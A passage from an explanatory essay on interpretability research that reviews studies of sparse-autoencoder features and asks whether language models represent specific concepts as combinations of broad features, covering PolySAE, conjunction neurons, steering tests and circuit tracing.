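and then adds Σᵣ sᵣ² cᵣ to the reconstruction, where each cᵣ is a learned vector. Squaring a sum produces products of its terms, just as (a + b)² contains 2ab. The triples work the same way, with cubes instead of squares. This adds about 690,000 parameters to the 25.2 million of an ordinary dictionary, or just under 3%.

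Because of the compression, all the pairs share the same 64 vectors cᵣ, in different mixtures. Squaring also produces a² and b² terms, so a single feature's contribution to the decoder's output can change nonlinearly with its activation, even when no other feature is active. Any benefit from the quadratic terms may therefore be unrelated to combining concepts.

Multiplying feature activations doesn't solve the binding problem by itself. Suppose one scene contains a red circle and a blue square, and another contains a blue circle and a red square. If the "red", "blue", "circle" and "square" features have the same activations in both scenes, their products are also the same, so no decoder can distinguish the scenes from those activations.

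### Better features, but not a better fit

Koromilas and colleagues trained PolySAE and ordinary dictionaries on four language models, using three sparsity rules for each. They tested how well a single feature could classify texts in six tasks, such as recognising a profession or a programming language. The table averages the scores over the three sparsity rules.

| Model | F1, ordinary dictionary | F1, PolySAE | Gain in points |
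|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 66.2 | 77.9 | 11.7 |
| Pythia-410M | 66.8 | 76.3 | 9.5 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 68.3 | 76.8 | 8.5 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 64.5 | 67.8 | 3.3 |

The average gain is about 8 points, though it is smallest for the largest model. But these probes use one feature at a time, taken directly from the encoder, so the score doesn't measure combinations. The gain means that training with the new decoder made individual features more useful. Koromilas and colleagues suggest that the interaction terms capture variation between contexts, which lets each feature have a single meaning.

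Ordinary dictionaries partly catch up with PolySAE when the probes can use more features. If we add the reported gains from using five features instead of one, PolySAE's average lead shrinks to about 5.5 points, and the ordinary TopK dictionary for Gemma 2 2B leads by about 7 points.

PolySAE had a higher reconstruction error than the ordinary dictionary in seven of the twelve comparisons, a lower one in three, and the same in two. The differences were small. We might expect a richer decoder to reconstruct activations better, whether or not its extra terms mean anything. The higher errors must come from training, since PolySAE could match an ordinary dictionary by setting those terms to zero. Still, we would expect a clear improvement if products of features made up a large part of the model's activations and 64 or 128 shared vectors could capture them.

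### Do the interaction terms represent composition?

Koromilas and colleagues tested whether the pair terms merely reflect which features often fire together. They calculated the strength of each pair's term from the trained decoder. Across pairs, this strength had a correlation of only 0.06 with how often the two features fired together. For an ordinary dictionary, they instead used the covariance of the two features' activations, which had a correlation of 0.82 with how often the features fired together.

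The comparison is uneven because covariance is calculated from the features' activations, so it rises almost automatically when two features fire together more often. A quantity calculated from the ordinary decoder's weights, such as the similarity of two decoder directions, would be a fairer baseline. A correlation near zero is evidence that the interaction terms don't just reflect how often features fire together. But random weights would also have a correlation near zero, so this result isn't enough to show that the terms represent meaning.

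The team tested meaning separately. Among the 10,000 most active features, about 292,000 pairs had a non-negligible interaction. The team gave GPT-4o-mini 70,000 of these pairs, along with typical tokens for each feature and texts where both were active. It then asked the model to rate how well the texts matched the concept implied by the pair. About 12% of the pairs scored above 0.9. Examples include "DNA" and "mod", which were both active on "genetically-modified", and "economic" and "magazine", which were both active on *The Economist*.

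Many pairs of features in an ordinary dictionary might also pass this test. For example, when a surgery feature and a transgender feature are both active, the text is quite likely to be about gender reassignment surgery, and a plain conjunction captures that. A useful control would score pairs that are active together just as often but have weak interaction terms. If those pairs scored as well, the interaction terms would add little information beyond joint activity.

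Steering comes closest to testing the model itself. For 27 combined concepts, the team added the decoder directions of both features to GPT-2 Small's activations and measured how highly the model ranked the expected word. PolySAE's directions improved the word's rank in 230 of 324 cases and worsened it in three. They also worked better than an ordinary dictionary's directions for 21 of the 27 concepts. In one prompt about a controversial cross-border pipeline, adding PolySAE's directions for "Canada" and "oil" made the model output Keystone XL. With the ordinary dictionary's directions, it output Trans Mountain, which is also a Canadian oil pipeline.

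However, the team added only dᵢ + dⱼ and left out the interaction vector pᵢⱼ. The experiment therefore supports ordinary additive combination, in which adding two directions can move the model towards a more specific concept. It doesn't directly support the claim that the concept needs a term of its own. The 27 concepts also came from the team's examples of PolySAE interactions, which may favour PolySAE's features. One could test the interaction terms by steering with dᵢ + dⱼ alone and then with pᵢⱼ included, keeping the total length of the steering vector the same.

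The sums also matched the concepts only roughly. The team estimated each concept's direction by subtracting GPT-2's average activation on 20 sentences without the concept from its average on 20 sentences with it. PolySAE's sums averaged a cosine similarity of 0.37 with these directions, compared with 0.31 for the ordinary dictionary. At 0.37, a sum accounts for only about 14% of the concept direction's squared length.

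### How a network can compute a conjunction

A network doesn't need a special decoder to give a combination its own direction, because one ordinary neuron can do it. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, start from the formula

ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

where x₁ and x₂ are each 0 or 1. The result is 1 if both are 1, and 0 otherwise. For a conjunction of k properties, the neuron adds all k and subtracts k − 1.

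The neuron's output weights then determine what it adds to later activations. This can be any vector, so a combined concept can have a meaning that the sum of its parts lacks. If x₁ is "capital city" and x₂ is "Portugal", the neuron could add a Lisbon direction that resembles neither. A neuron that detects the pieces of the name "Starbucks" could likewise add a direction for the coffee company.

Giving every pair of properties its own neuron would take 499,500 neurons for 1,000 properties. Hänni and colleagues prove that a layer can detect pairs with far fewer neurons if only a few properties are present at once. Each neuron takes input from a random subset of the properties and activates when at least two of them are present. A later layer then detects a particular pair by averaging the activations of all the neurons that take input from both properties.

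Suppose 20 neurons take input from both "capital city" and "Portugal", and one of them also takes input from "red" and "coffee". On a text about Lisbon, all 20 activate at 1, so their average activation is 1. On a text about red coffee cups, only that one neuron activates, and the average is 0.05. No single neuron represents Lisbon, because the conjunction is spread over neurons that each respond to many other pairs.

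If the properties arrive on separate inputs, the number of neurons needed grows only as a power of the logarithm of m, the number of properties. If the properties are themselves in superposition, it grows roughly as the square root of m, times further logarithmic factors. These results concern very large networks. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* gives a bound for separate inputs that includes a factor of log⁸ m. For 1,000 properties, that factor is about 5 million (using natural logarithms), ten times the number of pairs, so the proof doesn't establish that the method saves neurons at that size. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (2024) extends the theory to many conjunctions of several properties at once, which is closer to what Bexley would need.

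### A direction that the dictionary misses

If a model computes Lisbon this way, its activation might be

capital city + Portugal + v

where v is the new Lisbon direction. Suppose that all three vectors have length 1 and are at right angles, and that the dictionary has features for only the first two. The reconstruction then keeps two-thirds of the squared length and leaves v in the error. The rule for Lisbon would still work perfectly, even if every later layer read only v.

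In this case, the compositional reading would correctly describe how the model arrived at Lisbon but not how it represents Lisbon afterwards. A larger dictionary might find v, but no dictionary trained on a layer before the model computes the conjunction could.

The existence of such a direction doesn't mean that the model uses it, either. Hänni and colleagues prove that a wide enough layer with random, untrained weights contains a readable direction for the conjunction of every pair of features. A probe for "capital city and Portugal" could therefore succeed by reading a by-product that the rest of the network doesn't use. They caution that some sparse autoencoder features may likewise represent things the model never uses.

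The theory assumes that properties are either present or absent. With graded activations, a single strong property can activate the neuron, just as it can push a weighted sum over its threshold. The properties must also be readable with little error. Hänni and colleagues show that a probe can sometimes separate each of two properties perfectly even though the gap between present and absent is too small for any single layer to make their conjunction separable. They acknowledge that this whole way of looking at computation could be confused.

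### Separate spaces for identity and integration

Claflin (2026), in *Feature Integration Spaces*, proposes that the same activations in a network store both which concepts are present (identity) and how they combine (integration). For example, "surprise" suggests joy when combined with "birthday" but anxiety when combined with "diagnosis".

He trained a dictionary of 50,000 features on a middle layer of OpenLLaMA-3B, then trained a second network to predict the reconstruction error from the active features. The linear part of this network adds up the features, as an ordinary decoder does, but with new weights. The non-linear part multiplies pairs of features. Together they reduced the error by 23.4%, but the linear part supplied 95.5% of the correction.

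Much of that linear correction may have little to do with integration. For this comparison, Claflin limited the ordinary reconstruction to the 250 most active features, which gave an error of 0.367. He reports an error of 0.136 for the dictionary as originally trained. If the two figures are on the same scale, the linear part may mainly have reduced the error that the limit added.

When Claflin trained all the parts together, the error was 41.3% lower than an ordinary dictionary's. He also replaced the model's activations with the reconstructions and measured how much its next-word predictions changed. The joint system reduced this distortion by 51.9%. The linear part alone reduced it by 50.9% and the non-linear part alone by 8.6%, so multiplying features added only about one percentage point to the reduction from adding them. Claflin emphasises that the non-linear part is efficient, because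 it has just 3% of the parameters, but acknowledges that its gains largely overlap with those of the linear part.

A small average improvement could still matter for particular concepts, so Claflin looked for individual integration features. He trained another sparse autoencoder, with 7,500 features, on the second network's internal values. He then changed one of its features and measured the effect on words that were formal or casual, and emotional or neutral. The effect on emotional words depended on whether they were formal (p = 0.027). A feature with no true effect would produce a result at least this strong about once in 37 tests, and Claflin had picked this feature because it responded most strongly to the same two distinctions in the input. A comparison feature showed no such effect, but two features from one model are a small sample.

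Claflin also couldn't determine what the integration features mean. The tokens that activated them most were words such as "that" and punctuation such as closing brackets, even for features that affected the output. He suggests that the features represent relationships, which a list of top tokens wouldn't reveal. It is hard to say which concepts such a feature combines until someone can describe it and predict where it will be active.

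## Does the model use the combination, or does only the analyst?

Two features together could identify Lisbon perfectly even if the language model never combined them, because its later layers might use a Lisbon direction that the sparse autoencoder has no feature for.

Strongly active features often have little influence on the answer. Templeton and colleagues took the sentence about the capital of Kobe Bryant's state and set each active feature to zero, one at a time. Only three of the ten most active features were among the ten with the largest effects on "Sacramento". The influential features also depended on the question. When the researchers asked for the biggest rival of Bryant's team, the Bryant and Lakers features still had the largest effects, but the California and Los Angeles features had little effect. The researchers call the example somewhat cherry-picked.

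### What removing and adding features can show

To test whether a model uses a set S of features, researchers can remove the set from an activation x while the model runs:

x′ = x − Σᵢ∈S fᵢ(x) dᵢ

This leaves everything else unchanged, including the reconstruction error. Researchers can also add the same decoder directions to an activation where the concept is absent.

The answer to the test question has to depend on the specific concept. If the model forgets Lisbon's country after someone removes the "Portugal" feature, we learn about Portugal rather than Lisbon. A better question is which river flows through the city, because the Tagus is the wrong answer for both Madrid and Porto.

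| Test | Prediction if the model uses the combination | What a different result would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one feature | The model confuses Lisbon with places that fit the other feature | If nothing changes, other parts of the activation supply the same information |
| Remove the whole set | The model no longer answers "Tagus" | If it still does, it recognises Lisbon from something else |
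| Add the set to another city's activation | The answer changes to "Tagus" | If it doesn't, the model needs something the set lacks |
| Repeat with random sets of equal size | Much smaller effects | If the effects are similar, any disturbance of that size might cause them |

With two features, four measurements can show how they combine. Let g₁₁ be the model's score for an answer when both features are present, g₁₀ and g₀₁ the scores with only one, and g₀₀ the score with neither. The interaction is

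g₁₁ − g₁₀ − g₀₁ + g₀₀

If the score is 1 only when both features are present, the interaction is 1. If either feature alone is enough, the interaction is −1, and removing only one of them has no effect. If their effects add up, the interaction is 0.

An interaction of zero doesn't rule out the compositional reading. Suppose the model is choosing between Lisbon, Madrid, Porto and Marseille, and each feature adds 2 to the score of every city it fits. After the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities, Lisbon has a probability of 25% with neither feature, 44% with one and 78% with both. The model can therefore select a specific answer by adding up broad evidence, without a separate step that checks for both features.

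Adding two broad features can also produce the expected answer even if the model doesn't use them separately. Suppose the model uses only its own Lisbon direction, which has a cosine similarity of 0.3 with each feature's decoder direction. Adding 10 times each decoder direction moves the activation by 6 along the Lisbon direction, which may be enough to change the answer. Testing random sets of features wouldn't reveal this, because they would seldom point towards Lisbon. One remedy is to remove the Lisbon direction from both features before adding them, much as Chanin and colleagues removed the S direction from the "short" feature, but someone has to find the Lisbon direction first.

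### Steering with several features

*Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) gives an example where suppressing one feature at a time is misleading. When the researchers suppressed any one of three features at moderate strength, the model still wrote fluent, meaningful text. When they suppressed all three, it wrote grammatical sentences with no real content. The paper attributes this to the model using the other two features to make up for a single suppressed one.

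The strength of the intervention complicates the comparison. Three features with a coefficient of 500 each change the activation about as much as one feature with a coefficient of 1,000. At −1,000, each of the three alone could disrupt the answer to a prompt about an engine. Researchers therefore need to match the size of the total change as well as the number of features.

Control features should also be active, since removing an inactive feature changes nothing. The paper's controls came from the 1.4% of features most active on ordinary prompts, excluding those specific to the behaviour under study.

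Another paper from 2026, *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, found that steering worked better when it combined several features with similar representations. This supports using sets of features, but similar features may be pieces of one split concept. "Capital city" and "Portugal", by contrast, should have quite different directions. The steering test by Koromilas and colleagues is closer to the compositional reading because it added pairs such as "Canada" and "oil". It shows what the model does when someone adds the parts, but not whether the model relies on those parts when the concept is already in the text.

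### Four concepts with known values

Ordinary text rarely comes with a full list of its concepts, so it is hard to measure everything that steering changes. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, avoided this problem by generating about 383,000 sentences from an artificial grammar. Each sentence had a known value for four concepts:

- voice, which was active or passive
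- tense, which was present or past
- sentiment, which was positive, neutral or negative
- domain, which was news, science, fantasy or other

For example, "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings" is in the active voice and present tense, has positive sentiment, and is about science. The researchers could also make two values occur together more often, such as science and positive sentiment, to see whether a dictionary would fail to separate them. They trained dictionaries on the activations of Pythia-70M, a very small language model, and Gemma 2 2B, then tested them on sentences without these correlations.

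Ordinary probes on the activations identified the concepts much better than the best single features did. Most methods, including the probes, got worse when the correlation in the training data exceeded 0.5.

A simple classifier that read all the features in a dictionary could still recover the concepts almost perfectly. Most features were informative about only one concept, but each concept was spread over many features. Sparse probes needed at least ten features before their performance began to level off, and with ReLU dictionaries it hadn't levelled off even at 10 to 50 features.

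Ten features that all concern only science look more like pieces of a split concept than broad features that combine to specify it.

### Steering one concept changes others

Mueller and colleagues then tested whether they could change each concept separately. For each value of a concept, such as "science", they estimated which feature had the most influence on a probe at the model's final layer. They selected features by influence because earlier research had found that the features that best detect a concept often differ from those that control the output. They set the selected feature to five times its maximum activation and used final-layer probes to measure what changed.

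They calculated the selectivity of each feature as

(size of the change in the target) / (total size of the changes in the values of other concepts)

The table shows results for dictionaries trained on data with a weak correlation of 0.1. The sparse shift autoencoder learns from the differences between pairs of activations.

| Dictionary | Pythia-70M, average (best) | Gemma 2 2B, average (best) |
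|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.30 (0.89) | 0.25 (1.16) |
| TopK | 0.27 (0.74) | 0.25 (1.21) |
| Sparse shift | 0.33 (0.85) | 0.30 (0.75) |

A selectivity of 0.25 means that the unintended changes add up to four times the intended one. For each target, seven to nine values of other concepts could change, so a typical unintended change is about half the size of the intended one. The features pushed their targets in the right direction, and a few were quite selective, but most also changed concepts they were not supposed to affect. The final-layer probes were accurate and specific, so they are unlikely to have caused the low selectivity.

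Mueller and colleagues also steered with two features from different concepts at once. The sum of the separate effects closely predicted the combined effect, with an R² between 0.93 and 1.00, where 1 is a perfect prediction. The researchers conclude that the features act on disjoint subspaces, meaning separate parts of the activation space, even though their effects on the output overlap.

An invented example shows how both results can be true. Suppose one feature raises the score for science by 3 and the score for positive sentiment by 1, while another raises science by 0.5 and positive sentiment by 2. Together they raise science by 3.5 and positive sentiment by 3. Adding the separate effects predicts the joint effect exactly, even though each feature changes both concepts.

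The compositional reading predicts some side effects for a broad feature. A "Portugal" feature should make both Lisbon and Porto more likely, and adding a "capital city" feature should favour Lisbon. However, a science feature that changes the tense of a sentence is a problem, because a combination of such features could change many things besides its target. In a larger set, the unwanted effects might partly cancel or build up.

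Mueller and colleagues didn't steer with the whole set of features for one concept, so their study doesn't show which of these happens. Their concepts are also common and general, unlike a London borough, and their sentences vary much less than ordinary text. But the study clearly shows that a concept can be easy to read from a dictionary's features even when no single feature controls it cleanly.

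### Editing one part of a sentence

In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) compared dictionary features with directions they calculated from labelled examples. They used the indirect object identification task, in which GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to". The right answer is the indirect object, "Mary".

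Earlier work by Wang and colleagues had traced how GPT-2 does this. Some attention heads (components that move information between tokens) detect which name occurs twice and where it is. Others then copy the remaining name to the output. Makelov and colleagues therefore described each sentence by three attributes: the indirect object (IO), the subject (S) and which of the two names comes first (Pos). They approximated an attention head's activation as

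a ≈ ā + u_IO + u_S + u_Pos

Here ā is the average activation over all the sentences. The vector for "IO is Mary" is the average activation over sentences where Mary is the indirect object (IO), minus ā. To change the indirect object from Mary to another name, they subtracted Mary's vector and added the other name's.

An edit succeeded if GPT-2 then gave the same answer as when the researchers inserted the actual activation from a sentence with the other name. The researchers used edits with these supervised directions as the benchmark for the dictionaries.

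To edit an activation with the dictionaries, Makelov and colleagues compared it with a target activation from a sentence that had the desired attribute. They removed features from the original and added features from the target, with at most k changes in total, to bring the edited activation as close as possible to the target. In the main test, k was 2, so they could remove one feature and add one.

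The researchers also measured how much of the original reconstruction each edit removed, because an edit can succeed by replacing everything. If a dictionary had a merged feature for every combination of the three attributes, swapping one feature would always give the right answer, but it would replace all three attributes at once. Such a dictionary would need about 100,000 features, far more than the researchers used.

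Ordinary ReLU dictionaries did much worse than the supervised directions, and allowing more than two changes helped only slightly. TopK dictionaries and gated ones (which compute whether a feature is on separately from its strength) came close to the supervised directions, especially when the researchers chose the best features for each edit. Both did less well with features chosen for how accurately they detected the attribute. As a control, the researchers trained a dictionary with its decoder directions fixed at their random starting values, and its edits were significantly worse.

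The successful edits are evidence that GPT-2 uses the parts of a combination. The TopK dictionaries represented each activation with three active features, and no dictionary was large enough to have a feature for every combination of names and order. A few features together specified the combination, and changing one or two of them changed the model's answer in the expected way.

But these dictionaries were trained only on sentences of this kind, so they had little else to represent. ReLU dictionaries trained on ordinary web text did even worse at editing than task-specific ReLU dictionaries. The attributes also came from an existing account of how the model does the task, and no comparable account exists of how a model distinguishes Bexley from Havering.

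Makelov and colleagues also tested the reconstructions as a whole. They replaced each activation with its reconstruction to see whether it was sufficient for the task. They then tested whether the reconstruction was necessary by replacing the activation with

ā + (a − â)

where â is the reconstruction. This keeps the reconstruction error but removes everything the features say about the particular sentence. If the model can still do the task, the error contains the information it needs.

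The task-specific ReLU dictionaries did well on both tests, but the ones trained on web text did not. The same approach could be useful for a borough without its own feature. If the model could still answer questions about Bexley from the average activation plus the reconstruction error, it wouldn't need a combination of features.

### Dallas, Texas, Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model might get the answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to its capital, or it might have memorised it.

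The features in this study came from a cross-layer transcoder rather than a sparse autoencoder. A transcoder learns to predict the output of a block of neurons from the block's input, and in the cross-layer version a feature can contribute to several later layers. This makes it easier to trace how one feature affects another. The transcoder had 30 million features across all the model's layers.

The team calculated which features influenced the answer and each other. They then manually grouped features with related meanings into "supernodes", such as "Texas" and "say a capital". In their simplified diagram, "Dallas" activates "Texas", "capital" activates "say a capital", and "Texas" and "say a capital" both promote "say Austin". "Dallas" also promotes "say Austin" directly.

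To check the diagram against the real model, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed each group by setting its features to negative multiples of their original values:

| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| Suppress "Dallas" | "Texas" weakens, "say a capital" hardly changes, and the model names other state capitals |
| Suppress "capital" | "Say a capital" weakens and "Texas" hardly changes |
| Suppress "say a capital" | The model gives answers that aren't capitals |
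| Replace "Texas" with "California" | The model answers "Sacramento" |

The best evidence comes from replacing the "Texas" features with "California" features from a similar prompt about Oakland. The combination of "California" with the existing request for a capital led to the correct answer, "Sacramento", which random damage to the model would be very unlikely to produce. Some replacements that weren't US states also worked, but they needed larger changes.

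This is close to the Lisbon example, because the model combines a place with "capital" to reach one city. But Austin has its own features here, in the group "say Austin". The experiment therefore shows that broad features can help the model compute a specific concept, but not that they can represent a concept without its own feature.

The test is also limited as evidence of what the features normally do. Setting features to negative values pushes the model further than removing them would. Some effects on other features follow automatically from how the intervention works, so Lindsey and colleagues give most weight to changes in the model's answer. They chose the groups before running the interventions, so they could not fit the groups to the results, but the grouping still depended on their judgement. They say that their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts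 they tried, and that the published examples are successes.

Later studies found similar steps in another model. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) traced 50 questions about state capitals in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct using individual neurons, without a transcoder. For the Texas question, the key neurons formed six groups, including one for states and one for capitals. The two-step process is therefore unlikely to be a product of the transcoder alone. *ADAG* (2026) notes that both earlier analyses relied on manual interpretation, and uses the same questions to test a method that groups and describes the components automatically.

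Lindsey and colleagues also found a "rabbit" feature active before the line began, which suggested that the model had planned its rhyme. This result has been harder to reproduce. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) split it into three claims and tested them on open models. The paper confirmed one, but didn't find features for the planned word active before the line began. It doesn't treat this as a refutation, since its probes may have missed them. Still, the missing features are a reason not to assume that every circuit found in Claude 3.5 Haiku exists in other models.

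### Predicting when a combination will fail

If a model combines separate parts, it should make more mistakes when those parts are hard to tell apart. *Adversarial Concept Search* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the angle between two representations predicts these mistakes.

Overlap alone doesn't prevent a model from separating two parts. Let u and v be directions of length 1 with a cosine similarity of c. To measure how much of u is present without any interference from v, a later layer can use the vector

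w = (u − c v) / (1 − c²)

because w · u = 1 and w · v = 0. But the length of w is 1/√(1 − c²), so any random noise in the activation grows by that factor. It is 1 when u and v are at right angles, 1.67 when c is 0.8 and 3.2 when c is 0.95. Similar directions are therefore harder to separate reliably, even when a perfect method exists for noiseless activations.

Lu and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.2 3B with questions such as the birth year of the author of *1984*. They kept only questions where the model could answer both steps separately, in this case who wrote *1984* and when George Orwell was born. Any mistake on the full question was therefore a failure to combine facts the model knew.

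For each step, they took the activation at the last token and subtracted the average for similar prompts, so that the wording and general topic didn't dominate the comparison. They then measured the angle between the two vectors without showing the model the full question. The closer the angle was to 90 degrees, the more often the model answered correctly. When they grouped the questions by how much the vectors overlapped, the correlation between overlap and accuracy was −0.855.

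That figure describes averages over groups, so the prediction for any single question is less certain. Still, ranking individual questions by overlap identified the model's mistakes better than chance.

The same pattern appeared in two other settings. In small models trained to follow artificial commands such as "jump twice", accuracy was lower when the vectors for a command's parts overlapped more. Models trained on more of the possible commands also had vectors closer to right angles. Llama was more likely to fail to recall a fact in another language when the fact's English representation overlapped more with the directions typical of that language.

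These results fit the idea that models combine separately represented parts, but they are correlations. Questions whose steps have similar representations might be harder for some other reason. The vectors also come directly from the model's activations and represent whole questions, so each may contain many features. To test the idea more directly, researchers could measure the angle between two broad features and check whether it predicts how well the model identifies the concept they specify together. They could then reduce the overlap between the features while the model runs and see whether it makes fewer mistakes.
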